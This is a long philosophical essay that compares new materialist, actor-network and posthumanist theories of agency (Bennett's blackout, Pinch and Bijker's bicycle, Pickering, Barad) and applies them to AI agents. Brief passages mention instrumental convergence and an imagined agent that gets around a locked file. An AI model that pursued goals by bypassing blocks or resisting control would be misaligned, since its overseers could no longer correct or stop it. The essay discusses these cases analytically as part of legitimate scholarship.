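# New materialist and posthumanist theories of distributed agency, tested on AI agents

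## What are new materialism, posthumanism, constructivism and AI agents?

New materialism is a family of theories in philosophy and the humanities that treat matter as active rather than passive. Posthumanism overlaps with it. These theorists use the word for a critique of the idea that the autonomous, rational human is the measure and centre of things, though others sometimes use it for the wish to enhance humans with technology. Writers in both traditions deny that only humans have agency, the capacity to act. Many go further and hold that agency is distributed, meaning that people, things and forces produce effects together and no single one of them is the agent.

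The political theorist Jane Bennett has described a failing power grid as having agency, and the sociologist Bruno Latour wrote a history of Louis Pasteur's work in which the bacteria are actors alongside the scientist. A more recent candidate is the AI agent, an AI system, usually a language model with tools and memory, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For these theorists, it might be just one more nonhuman participant, but it appears to choose among several ways of reaching a result, which a power grid does not do. Whether that difference matters depends on what agency means, and the theorists developed their definition in opposition to an older one.

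### The standard account of agency

Most English-speaking philosophers take an agent to be something that can act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces this view to Aristotle and Hume, and its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light, alerting a burglar, who flees. She meant to turn on the light and didn't know about the burglar. But alerting him was still her action, because it was the same event as something she intended, or at least resulted from it. If a short circuit had turned on the light, the burglar would still have fled, but no one would have acted.

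On this account, acting intentionally goes with acting for a reason, which typically combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. She wanted to see, and she believed the switch would help. Davidson added that the desire and the belief (later philosophers often say the intention) must cause the movement in the right way, but it is hard to say what the right way is. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. Such deviant causal chains remain the most serious problem for the theory.

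New materialists object mainly to two requirements of the standard account of agency. The account requires an agent to have a mind that represents the world, and it places agency inside one individual, whose own mental states cause its actions.

Some theorists hold that agency requires intentions, others that it requires only goals or only effects. Simple organisms seem to act, though it is far from clear that they have beliefs. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have attitudes such as belief. Daniel Dennett held that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs, desires and agency to something whenever doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. In a very broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agency is "virtually everywhere", since any two things in a causal relation act on each other.

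Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to use the word "agency". A defender of Davidson can say that the standard theory describes one important kind of agency and let other theorists use the word for other kinds. The disagreement becomes substantive if a theorist who uses the word more broadly can no longer distinguish things that merely have effects from things that pursue goals.

### Theories that extend agency beyond humans

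Actor-network theory is the oldest of the schools relevant here. Latour and Michel Callon in Paris and John Law in England developed it in the 1980s to study science and technology by tracing how human and nonhuman actors join into networks. Callon's best-known study (1986) concerns a project to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. The scallop larvae stopped attaching themselves to the collectors that marine biologists had put down for them, and the fishermen broke an agreement and dredged the protected stock. Callon deliberately described both in the same terms, as dissidence.

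Latour's general term for such participants is "actant", which he took from the narrative theorist A. J. Greimas. It covers anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. The entry on agency in the online reference Critical Posthumanism (2018) quotes Latour's 1996 definition of an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". Under this definition, an actant needs no beliefs or desires, and a thing can qualify because others treat it as active.

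Posthumanism has broader sources. In *After the Human*, Vint (2020) cites the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's view that women's, ethnic, postcolonial and queer studies belong to its history, as protests against a narrow canon of Western knowledge. Vint gives equal weight to how thoroughly science and technology pervade daily life. Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) challenged the boundaries between human, animal and machine. N. Katherine Hayles traced the idea of disembodied information through the history of cybernetics in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), and has since written about "cognizers", a category that includes organisms and some machines. Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) replaces the rational subject of older humanism with a self-organising life force she calls *zoe*.

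Braidotti and Manuel DeLanda independently coined the name "new materialism" in the second half of the 1990s. The field's two most cited books are Karen Barad's *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007) and Bennett's *Vibrant Matter* (2010). Barad, who trained as a physicist, uses "intra-action" to describe a process in which things come into being through their relation to each other. Bennett places agency in assemblages, changeable groupings of diverse elements that have effects none of them would have alone. Her main example is the North American blackout of 2003. New materialists disagree about how far to extend these ideas. Braidotti emphasizes life, whereas Bennett extends vitality to metals and storms. Diana Coole prefers the term "agentic capacity" because she thinks philosophers made the word "agency" to fit human subjects.

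"More-than-human" is a looser label, which commits a researcher to fairly little about what matter is. The philosopher David Abram introduced the phrase in 1996, and geographers and anthropologists use it for research that treats animals, plants and landscapes as participants in events.

These schools share people and vocabulary. Braidotti belongs to two of them, and Bennett borrows the term "actant" from Latour. They differ mostly in where they start. Actor-network theorists start with a method of following the actors without deciding in advance which of them count. New materialists start with a claim about what the world is like. Posthumanists start by criticizing the ideal of the human subject and its exclusion of many people.

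### The bicycle, and the turn against constructivism

Constructivism, the other approach in this comparison, holds that the social groups that interpret and shape a technology determine what it is and does. Its classic statement is *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984), which uses the bicycle as its example. Pinch and Bijker adopted a rule from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had urged sociologists to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist can't say that people came to believe in X-rays because X-rays exist, and must give a social explanation instead. They wanted to treat machines the same way, so that "it worked better" would no longer explain why one design won.

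Their analysis begins with relevant social groups, which are sets of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact. Something counts as a problem only if it is a problem for one of these groups. The riders of the high-wheeled bicycle were mostly young men "of means and nerve", who saw it as sporting equipment. Women were another group, and in 1885 a magazine told one of them that riding might be excusable if she had no other means of getting to church. There were also anti-cyclists, who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

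The next step is to show interpretive flexibility. The young men saw the high-wheeler as a fast machine, while women and older men saw it as dangerous, because a large stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebar. The pedals drove the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel went faster at the same rate of pedalling. Makers seeking speed built larger wheels, and the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had one of 56 inches. Concern about danger favoured other designs. Pinch and Bijker insist that these meanings were more than different opinions about one object, because they led to different chains of problems and solutions, and eventually to different machines.

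Closure is the point at which the argument stops and the design settles. The groups involved need only see the original problem as solved, whether or not it has been. Sometimes a maker tries to persuade them with words alone, as when an advertisement for the "Facile" bicycle promised "almost absolute safety". The air tyre came to be seen as the solution to a different problem. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem. The public found the tyre ridiculous, most engineers thought it a monstrosity, and one early reviewer feared that it would slip on muddy roads. Then somebody fitted it to a racing bicycle, and it outpaced everything on the track. Cyclists and the public now saw the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible. The safety bicycle, with its low wheels, chain drive and air tyres, took nineteen years to settle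 into a standard form, from 1879 to 1898.

A new materialist would ask what the tyre itself did in this story. The explanation moves from one group's view to another's, and treats the rubber and compressed air as passive until people give them a meaning. Haraway made the general complaint in 1988, when she asked scholars to picture the object of knowledge as an actor and not as "a screen or a ground or a resource". By the 2010s enough people shared it for the movement to have a name. Richard Grusin organised a conference on "the nonhuman turn" in 2012 and published the papers in 2015 as *The Nonhuman Turn*. The book groups new materialism with assemblage theory, systems theory and several other schools. They disagree about much, but all oppose the habit of explaining the world by the meanings people give it. The book distinguishes this group from accounts in which humans become posthuman,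 since it holds that humans have always developed together with nonhumans. (Many posthumanists would say the same of themselves; Hayles wrote in 1999 that we have always been posthuman.) A review, *The Nonhuman Turn. Edited by Richard Grusin*, quotes the book's list of nonhuman actors, which includes technologies as well as animals and bodies.

The racetrack example gives each side some support. No social group decided how fast the tyre would roll, and the laughter stopped because of something that happened on the track. But Pinch and Bijker anticipated this objection, pointing out that nothing forced anyone to treat the race as the test. A critic could have replied that speed is not what matters most in a bicycle, or that a smooth track is a poor guide to a cobbled road. The two camps have also worked together. Bijker and Law (1992) edited a volume that includes Bijker's study of fluorescent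 lighting and Law and Callon's "network analysis" of an aircraft project.

### What an AI agent is

Computer scientists disagree about agency almost as widely as philosophers do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from their field. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would seem to include a thermostat. A much stricter one, from Shavit and colleagues in 2023, requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress goal-directed action in many domains with limited outside control. They do not require beliefs or desires like a person's, noting that a robot can find its way around a room without beliefs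 about the room that resemble ours. Their view falls between Davidson's and Latour's, because it requires goals but not a humanlike mind.

An AI agent of late 2026 combines a model, usually a large language model, with a scaffold, tools and memory. The model by itself only takes in text (or images) and produces more. The scaffold is ordinary software that runs a loop around the model. It gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model requests a tool, the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result, and the model produces its next step. Memory, often just files or a database, stores what the model will need later. The model seems to make the decisions, but it can do very little without the other parts. Engineers can also run many copies of one model at once, each with its own piece of the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams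 with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents, all running an early version of the same Anthropic model, that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anthropic had published the first complete proof of that kind in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, under one researcher.

That figure is easy to confuse with the better-known "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR publishes for each model it tests. A time horizon measures difficulty. It is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can work alone. METR put GPT-5, an August 2025 model, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks, most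 of them in software, no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR also does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so using many agents does not by itself demonstrate a long horizon.

Arguments about the dangers of AI focus on goals for two reasons. A system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome can look for another route when people block the first. Resources and freedom from interference also help with almost any outcome, a point known as instrumental convergence. The worry is greatest for a system that keeps one goal across many settings, because correcting its behaviour in one setting would leave the same goal in place in the next.

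## How does agency work when it belongs to an assemblage?

In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), Bennett argues that a power grid can act even though it has no goal to carry from one setting to the next. Her main evidence is the North American blackout of August 2003. To explain how the grid acts, she combines Spinoza's idea of what keeps a body in existence with a twentieth-century idea about groupings that nobody runs. Latour, Barad and the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering also deny that agency is located inside single actors. They start from roads, quantum physics and laboratory machines, respectively, and disagree with Bennett and with one another about what acts.

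### Striving bodies and groupings without a head

Baruch Spinoza, writing in the seventeenth century, held that only one substance exists, which he called God or Nature. Particular things, such as a ship or a person, are modes of that substance, or forms that it takes. Every mode strives to go on existing, and Spinoza called this striving *conatus*. In a very simple body, conatus is little more than inertia. In a complex body, it is the effort to keep the parts in the relation of movement and rest that makes the body what it is. Other bodies keep disturbing that relation. An animal, for instance, loses heat to the air and has to find food. A body that only repeated itself would soon fall apart, so to last it has to combine with other bodies in new ways.

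Bennett concludes from this that bodies become more powerful by joining with bodies of other kinds. She applies this principle to her own chapter, saying that its sentences came from her memories and intentions but also from intestinal bacteria, eyeglasses, blood sugar, a plastic keyboard and birdsong from an open window. The list is a little too inclusive, since the chapter would presumably have made the same argument if a different bird had been singing, whereas different intentions would have produced a different chapter. Bennett accepts that some members of a grouping have more power than others, but she offers no way to tell how much more.

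Bennett takes her word for such a grouping, assemblage, from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage keeps working even though some of its members pull against it, unlike the traditional picture of an organism, in which every organ serves the whole. Bennett also says it has no "central head", meaning that no member can consistently determine what the group does. This leaves room for one member to decide a particular event. Because the group has effects of its own, which Bennett calls emergent, she credits the group itself with agency, in addition to the force its members have.

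### The blackout as Bennett tells it

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated in its *Interim Report* (2003) that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

In Bennett's account, several generators in Ohio and Michigan shut down for reasons that were at first unrelated, and the electricity shifted to other lines. A brush fire burnt one line and others touched trees, which pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Devices that protect individual plants and lines from heat or low voltage disconnected them, and each disconnection increased the strain on the rest of the grid. In one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie dropped out. By the end, more than a hundred power plants had shut down, including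 22 nuclear reactors, and Bennett reports that investigators still did not know why the cascade had stopped.

She then looks more closely at two participants, electricity and the federal regulator. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current rise and fall in waves. When the waves are in step, they deliver active power, which lights lamps and runs hair dryers. When they are out of step, some of the power is reactive. Reactive power does not turn a motor, but it maintains the voltage that active power needs to get through. Refrigerators, air conditioners and heavily loaded transmission lines need a lot of it, and because it fades over distance, someone has to generate it close to where it is used.

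A federal law of 1992 separated the production of electricity from its distribution. Utilities could now buy power from distant plants, and this long-distance trade loaded the lines more heavily, so they used up more reactive power. The plants had little reason to produce it, because doing so cut into the active power they could sell. Electricity Forum's *Elusive Force May Lie at Root of Blackout* quotes Karl Stahlkopf, a utility executive who had studied an earlier blackout: "The real money is in the watts, not the VAR's" (VARs are the unit of reactive power). Bennett calls the outcome a tragedy of the commons. The grid ran short of the reactive power that everyone relied on, although no one who supported the law had wanted this.

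Electricity also behaved unexpectedly that day. After the lines along the southern shore of Lake Erie disconnected, the power that had been using them reversed direction and flowed counterclockwise in a huge loop from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Bennett writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". She borrows Latour's phrase "slight surprise of action" for results that arise only through the action itself and that no one could have predicted from the participants' aims or characteristics.

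"Chooses" is the wrong word if she means it literally. Current divides among all the paths open to it according to how strongly each one opposes it, even when a path is about to burn out. Finding another route when the first is blocked can be a sign of pursuing a goal, and the power did find another route, but nothing selected the loop through Ontario because of where it led.

### The market, the utility and the official investigation

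The best-known complaint about this chapter is that it excuses a company. Cubitt (2010), in *Problems with Bennett's Vibrant Matter*, argues that Bennett traces the power failure to chaotic flows in a complex network and leaves out the interaction between two systems, the public utility and the deregulated market. He compares the case with California, where the energy company Enron had lobbied for deregulation. By his figures, the state had one serious rolling blackout before it deregulated and 38 in the months before it reversed the policy. In Ohio, Cubitt says, the utility FirstEnergy put its share price ahead of a safe and reliable supply.

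This fails as a charge of omission, because the 1992 law is half of Bennett's explanation for the shortage of reactive power, and she names FirstEnergy among the corporations that had been "milking the grid" without maintaining it. When a reader commenting on Cubitt's post pointed to her passage on deregulation, he answered "OK" and objected instead that Bennett still keeps the political and economic machine apart from the technical one. He proposed describing the grid as a set of incompatible demands, including the demand that it never stop working. This criticism is more interesting, and in some ways addressing it would mean applying Bennett's own method more thoroughly.

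The official findings are a bigger problem for her argument. She cites only one paper from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, a September 2003 timeline of about twenty events. The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, came out in April 2004. Investigators had simulated the grid as it stood at 15:05, just before the first of FirstEnergy's key lines failed, and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. *August 14th Blackout* concludes that no electrical condition before 15:05 directly caused the blackout.

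The investigators also tested whether long-distance trade was to blame. Power passing through, which FirstEnergy was neither buying nor selling, made up only 10 per cent of the load on the lines around Cleveland and Akron. Most of the rest was going to local customers on a hot afternoon. The Task Force ruled out the flows across the Midwest as a cause of the blackout's start, or even a contributing factor. Reactive power was short around Cleveland, but the investigators wrote that the shortage was "not a cause in itself". Any grid engineer would have known that a line's consumption of reactive power rises with the square of the current, so that carrying 10 per cent more power takes 21 per cent more reactive power (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). The investigators faulted FirstEnergy for not planning for this. Four or five banks of capacitors, which help to supply reactive power, were out of service that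 day for routine inspection, which utilities normally do outside the peak season. At 13:31 a large generating unit near Cleveland shut down automatically while its operator was trying to get more reactive power out of it.

The Task Force sorted the causes of the Ohio phase into four groups:

- FirstEnergy had not studied the weaknesses of its own system, and the regional reliability council had not checked its work.
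- Its control room did not know what state the grid was in. The main alarm system had failed, and there was no adequate backup.
- It had let trees grow into the lines. This was the common cause behind the loss of three high-voltage lines and one smaller one. One of the three tripped without being overloaded at all.
- The organisations that oversaw reliability across the region lacked the live data to warn it.

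These findings support Cubitt's suspicion of FirstEnergy, but he misreports one of them. He gives the fourth cause as FirstEnergy persuading its overseers not to inspect it, whereas the investigators found only that the regional council had failed to make an independent review, which they listed under the first group. The investigators did not entirely rule out deregulation as a cause. They thought that more load on a grid with little new investment was probably putting the system under greater stress, and left the matter for a separate study. But their findings do contradict Bennett's specific chain of causes, from long-distance trading to a shortage of reactive power to the start of the blackout.

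Her picture fits the next phase much better. Once four of FirstEnergy's lines had gone down, the pattern of flows across the whole system did affect where the cascade went and how fast. From about 16:06 it spread through thousands of pieces of equipment with no one directing it. During the earlier failure in Ohio, there was at least an organisation whose job was to be in charge.

The two accounts also define "cause" differently. The Task Force explicitly links causes to the parties who had a duty to anticipate trouble, so by its definition a tree could never be one. NERC, the industry's own reliability body, took the same position in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), writing that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose". Bennett wants to count the tree as a cause, and no simulation could prove her wrong about that. But the choice of definition has practical results. Adrian Ivakhiv, who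 likes the idea of distributed agency, complains in *vibrant food & energy matters* (2010) that her chapter offers little help to someone who wants to prevent the next blackout. From the official list, however, a utility can learn to trim its trees, test its alarms and study its voltages.

### Efficacy, trajectory and causality

Bennett divides the idea of agency into three related ones. The first is efficacy, the capacity to make something new happen. Moral philosophers have usually traced the new thing back to somebody's plan, but Bennett's version of efficacy doesn't require one. She does not deny that people have intentions, but she compares an intention to a pebble thrown into a pond. Its ripples merge with other ripples, so the pebble affects the final pattern less than the thrower might suppose.

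Trajectory is the idea closest to a goal. It means a direction, a movement away from somewhere, even if the destination is obscure or does not exist. Philosophers have generally understood direction as purpose and attributed purpose to a mind that can choose. Bennett wants to keep direction without requiring such a mind, and finds a model in Jacques Derrida's "messianicity", his name for the way things hold us in suspense by promising something that never fully arrives. She says this lets her affirm that assemblages have a drive without implying that they have intentions or purposes.

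In her notion of trajectory, a process tends towards some outcomes more than others. A grid that carries more load every year without new lines is tending towards collapse. But a trajectory has no end that the process could reach or miss, so nothing counts as failing to arrive or as correcting course. A person's wish to get home explains both why they planned to take the train and why they take the bus when the train is cancelled. A trajectory can't explain such a substitution, since the next movement depends only on how things are now arranged. The engineers on the Task Force made a related remark: "The bulk power system has no memory." Its ability to survive the next failure doesn't depend on what voltages were an hour earlier. Any direction it had came from the lines, the laws and the demand for air conditioning.

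Derrida is an odd choice here because his argument concerns how things appear to someone who is waiting, and a grid does not wait. The Chinese term *shi*, which Bennett takes up a few pages later, fits better. It comes from military strategy and names the potential in an arrangement of things, such as winds, moods and weapons, that a good general learns to recognize and use. An arrangement can have *shi* as a hillside has a slope, but the general still has to supply the goal.

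Causality is the third idea, and Bennett calls it the vaguest. If agency is distributed, efficient causation, in which one thing pushes the next as billiard balls do, will be very rare. She prefers "emergent" causality, which she takes from the political theorist William Connolly, in which effects feed back into whatever produced them. The cascade is a good example, because every disconnection resulted from strain and caused more of it. She also cites Hannah Arendt, who thought that historians could trace an event back to its origins but that nobody could have deduced the event from them beforehand. The blackout doesn't support this claim well, because although nobody could have predicted the day, engineers do calculate which failures a grid will survive, and one of the main findings against FirstEnergy was that it had not done those calculations.

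Bennett asks why we should call all this agency instead of simply saying that things take part in producing effects. Part of her answer is strategic, since the stronger word is more likely to shake people's belief that humans are exceptional. She adds that no one really knows what human agency is, so no one can be sure that nonhuman processes are different in kind. This second reason is weak, because not knowing how two things work is no evidence that they work alike. Bennett also concedes one known difference, that humans can experience themselves as forming intentions and can reflect on what they have done. She replies that this ability may have come from dealings with things. According to the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, early humans first began to reflect when they used stone tools, because a tool lying on the ground reminded them of a past need. But even if Stiegler is right about the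 origin, the tools still lack the ability.

### Latour's trials and speed bumps

One of Latour's definitions counts a thing as an actant if others treat it as active. Another depends only on what the thing does. In this second definition, which Bennett quotes in her preface, an actant is "any entity that modifies another entity in a trial", and an observer infers its competence from its performance instead of assuming it in advance. A trial is any encounter that could have gone differently. Latour's favourite example is Pasteur's study of lactic fermentation. At first Pasteur had only an unremarkable grey substance and a growing list of what happened when he added it to a sugary liquid. Only after many such trials could he name an organism and attribute these effects to it.

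The rule keeps a researcher from deciding too early what can act, but it covers only past trials. Two things with the same record may behave differently in the next trial, so the researcher cannot infer from the record alone what either was disposed to do.

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour describes a concrete speed bump on a university campus. A sign would rely on drivers' concern for students' safety, but the bump makes them slow down to protect their suspension. Latour calls what an actor tends to do or get done its program of action. The driver's program was to cross campus quickly, and the planners' was to protect pedestrians. The speed bump replaces both with a third program, which is to slow down to avoid damaging the car. Latour calls this change translation. He also speaks of delegation, because the concrete does a job that would otherwise need a police officer, even though the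 planners and engineers are no longer there.

The bump carries out its makers' wishes only in part. Drivers obeyed the sign out of conscience, but they slow for the bump out of self-interest, so it works even on those who have no conscience. It also slows ambulances, which no planner wants. Some of what happens on the street therefore results from the concrete rather than from anyone's intention. Latour concludes that action belongs to the whole association, and in the same chapter he attributes flying to the air force rather than to its bombers.

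Still, "program" means two different things in this story. If the council closes the road, the driver finds another way across campus. If every driver buys softer suspension, the speed bump stays the same, and whoever wants slower traffic has to build a higher one. The driver's program is a goal that can be pursued by other means, while the bump's is a single fixed effect that serves a purpose only as long as someone else makes sure it does.

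### Pickering's machines and the people who tune them

In 1992 Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, two critics of actor-network theory, posed a dilemma for sociologists who want to know what a material thing did, as opposed to what somebody says it did. If sociologists study scientists' descriptions of nature, they are still studying people. If they want to know what nature itself does, they have to take the scientists' word for it, since only scientists have the instruments. Callon and Latour answered with semiotics, the theory of signs. In a text, an actor can turn from a person into a thing and back again, so a sociologist can follow actors without first sorting them into people and things. In *The Mangle of Practice*, Pickering (1993) finds this answer clever but disappointing. Actor-network theorists had promised to get away from representations and talk about machines that do things,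 but when challenged they went back to texts.

Pickering's own solution relies on time. Until a new machine works, scientists know no more than sociologists about what it will do. An observer who follows events as they happen can therefore watch the machine's powers emerge without relying on the explanation scientists give afterwards. Pickering calls the process of adjusting the machine "tuning", as with a radio, except that nobody knows the signal in advance. For example, the Wassermann reaction, an early blood test for syphilis, at first detected 15 to 20 per cent of confirmed cases. After many people had adjusted the procedure, it detected 70 to 90 per cent.

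Pickering's main case is the bubble chamber, a device that makes the paths of subatomic particles visible. In the early 1950s physicists were interested in the so-called strange particles, but their cloud chambers, which were tanks of vapour, detected very few of them. Donald Glaser of the University of Michigan reasoned that a denser substance would give the particles more to hit and so produce more of the events he was looking for. He tried several liquids and solids but saw no tracks. Pickering calls each such failure a resistance, a block on the way to a goal, and each change of plan an accommodation. In 1952 Glaser succeeded with a superheated liquid under pressure. When he released the pressure, the liquid began to boil along the particles' paths and left strings of tiny bubbles.

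Glaser then ran into another resistance. He wanted to study cosmic rays, which arrive at random, so he needed a separate detector to set off the chamber whenever a ray came through. He wired one up and again saw no tracks. He tried other triggers, including one that responded to the small "plink" of the first boiling, but none worked. He concluded that the chamber took longer to expand than the tracks lasted, so he gave up on cosmic rays and moved to particle accelerators, where the particles arrive on a schedule. He had hoped to avoid this, because he disliked the factory-like teams at the big machines and had wanted his invention to save cosmic-ray physics as a place where one person could work in peace.

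By the end, the machine, Glaser's knowledge of it and his aims had each changed because of the others. Pickering calls this back-and-forth the "mangle", after the old device for squeezing water out of washing. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), he also calls it a "dance of agency". The scientist builds something and then steps back to see what it does, and what the scientist has to do next depends on the result.

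Pickering distinguishes between the human and nonhuman partners in this dance. Actor-network theorists insist on treating both in the same terms, and he announces, "with a thrill of transgression", that he will break this rule. Humans construct goals that refer to future states and then try to bring those states about, and he sees no reason to suppose that televisions or the double helices of DNA do the same. He still speaks of machines as having agency, noting that people have long spoken of agencies that have no intentions. He quotes William Whewell, who wrote in 1841 that men, horses, water, wind or steam may do the same work. But he says that he cannot understand what scientists do without mentioning their intentions, whereas he can understand what things do without attributing intentions to them. Glaser's story supports him, because "resistance" means an obstacle on the way to a goal,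 and only Glaser has a goal in the story. If he had not wanted a denser detector, the failure of bubbles to form in the liquids he tried would not have counted as resistance.

### Barad's cuts

Barad has objected that Pickering still treats agency as a property of individual entities, whether people, scallops or weather systems. For Barad, no such entities exist until something has drawn the boundaries between them. Barad's argument, set out in a 2003 article in the journal *Signs*, starts from the work of the physicist Niels Bohr.

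To measure a particle's position, a physicist needs an apparatus that stays put, such as a ruler nailed to a table. Without one, "position" has no definite meaning. To measure momentum, she needs a part that can move, so that she can see how hard the particle pushes it. The same part cannot be both fixed and free to move. Bohr, as Barad reads him, held that without the suitable apparatus there is no fact about the particle's position or momentum to know. Many people instead take Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that the particle has an exact position and momentum but we can't know both at once. The result of a measurement describes the whole arrangement of object and apparatus, which Bohr called a phenomenon.

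Barad builds a general theory of what exists on this idea. Barad uses the term "intra-action" because "interaction" suggests that two things exist before they meet. An "agential cut" separates the things by settling, for a given phenomenon, what counts as the object and what counts as the instrument that observes it. For example, light passing through two slits makes a pattern of bands, as waves would, but the bands disappear if the experimenter changes the apparatus to detect which slit each particle of light goes through. On Barad's account, describing light as a wave in one set-up and a particle in the other is not a contradiction, because the two set-ups make different cuts. "Wave" describes light together with the first apparatus, and "particle" describes light together with the second.

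On this view, agency is "an enactment, not something that someone or something has". It is the continual redrawing of such boundaries, with or without human participation. In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad says that individuals exist, but only within phenomena, and not as separate things with a fixed identity beforehand. Measurement is not arbitrary on this view, because once a cut is in place, the object leaves definite marks on the instrument. Being objective means answering for those marks.

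The physics experiments are compatible with Barad's view of agency but do not establish it. Bohr wrote about what we can know and say. Barad acknowledges that Bohr did not develop the claims about what exists, and describes the theory as an elaboration of views implicit in his writings. Other physicists have interpreted the same experiments differently. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, which makes the same predictions for experiments like these, particles always have definite positions. Extending Barad's view from laboratories to everything else needs a further argument. Barad denies that this step rests on an analogy and says that nothing in Bohr's reasoning justifies stopping at laboratories, but the article leaves much of the case to the later book, *Meeting the Universe Halfway*.

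The idea of a cut is useful even to someone who rejects the physics. The blackout inquiry made a cut by tying causes to duties, treating the utility as the cause and the trees as conditions it should have managed. Bennett makes the cut elsewhere in the same events. But the share of through traffic on the Cleveland lines was 10 per cent, whether one wants to blame a company or a market. Barad could accept this, since each apparatus leaves its own definite marks. A harder problem is that if agency is the reconfiguring of the world in general, a falling rock takes part in it just as Glaser does. Barad speaks of a responsibility to intervene in what the world becomes, but it is hard to see who could have that responsibility unless some parts of the world can consider alternatives and others cannot.

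### Where the four differ

| | What bears agency? | Does agency require goals? | Do boundaries come before action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett | The assemblage; each member also has some force of its own | No, a trajectory is enough | Largely yes: members have impulses of their own, though joining changes them |
| Latour | Any actant, but always in association with others | No, making a difference in a trial is enough | No: an actant's identity comes out of its trials |
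| Pickering | Humans and machines, each reshaping the other over time | No, but humans have goals and machines do not | In part: humans and machines differ from the start, but what each can do emerges in practice |
| Barad | Nothing bears it, because it is an enactment | No | No: the cut creates them |

The differences in the last column affect what an investigator can ask. Bennett and Pickering can ask what a particular thing, such as a generator or a detector, contributed. Latour can ask this once the trials are over. Barad's investigator must first say which cut makes it a single thing. This step seems more useful for something whose parts run on different machines and change from day to day than for a generator, where it may seem fussy.

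None of the four makes goals a condition of agency, so they agree on this more than their critics might expect. Only Pickering makes goals essential to his explanation, and he attributes them only to people. He denies them to televisions because televisions do not represent a future state and work to bring it about, not because they aren't human or alive. If a machine did organise its behaviour in that way, his argument would give him no reason to deny that it had goals.

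## What have these theories said about language models and AI agents?

Pickering denied that televisions and DNA have goals, and in 1993 he did not need to decide whether a machine that plans has them. Scholars who apply these theories to AI now have such machines to consider, but most of the work below starts from chatbots and from a dispute about whether a language model is the kind of thing that can be an agent.

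### The case against testing for agency

One way to settle that dispute is to check the model against a list of conditions for agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three: an agent must maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. ChatGPT fails the first two because its output doesn't keep it running and its goals come from people. It only partly meets the third, because it waits for a prompt.

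Puzio (2025), in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, rejects this whole approach because it treats agency as a property that a thing has or lacks, looks for that property inside a single thing, and takes human beings as the standard. The last objection doesn't really apply to Barandiaran and Almendros, since a bacterium can meet their conditions, but the first two do.

Puzio draws on actor-network theory and new materialism to replace the single candidate with a network. The network behind a language model includes the people who work on it, the large technology companies, the hardware and the natural environment, and she wants to keep their different kinds of agency distinct. If a chatbot declines to advise someone about a rash, Puzio's approach leads to the company that wrote the policy and the contractors who rated earlier answers, whereas a philosopher with a list of conditions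 for agency asks whether the model decided to decline. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* supports Puzio's focus by arguing that much of what passes for machine agency is human action that has become invisible during design, including programmers' choices and the labour of the "ghost workers" who prepare training data.

Her other addition is the word "material". Puzio distinguishes several ways in which language models are material, though people often think of them as immaterial. Companies need materials, energy and labour to produce them, they take concrete form in phones and laptops, and they affect users' bodies. The need for materials, energy and labour is familiar from criticism of AI's environmental impact, and pointing it out hardly requires a new theory of agency. But it has a practical consequence for AI agents. An agent that works for days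 needs processors, storage and electricity throughout, and whoever controls these can stop it.

The network approach adds good questions without showing that it was a mistake to ask what properties an AI has. An engineer can replace an AI agent's model while keeping its instructions, tools and scaffold the same. If the new agent finds a way around a locked file where the old one gave up, the difference comes from something about the model, however many people and machines helped to make it. Puzio's interest in the "specificities" of different agencies seems to call for such comparisons, which would identify properties of the models.

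Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue more directly against relying on properties to decide whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. The usual criteria, such as sentience or consciousness, require knowledge of a being's inner states. People infer those states in animals from shared ancestry and similar nervous systems, but software has neither. They therefore propose to assess the relationships that people form with these systems. Their cases all concern chatbots. A Google engineer declared in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Italian regulators banned the companion app Replika in 2023 after users reported dependence and grief, and in 2024 a family sued Character.ai over the death of a fourteen-year-old.

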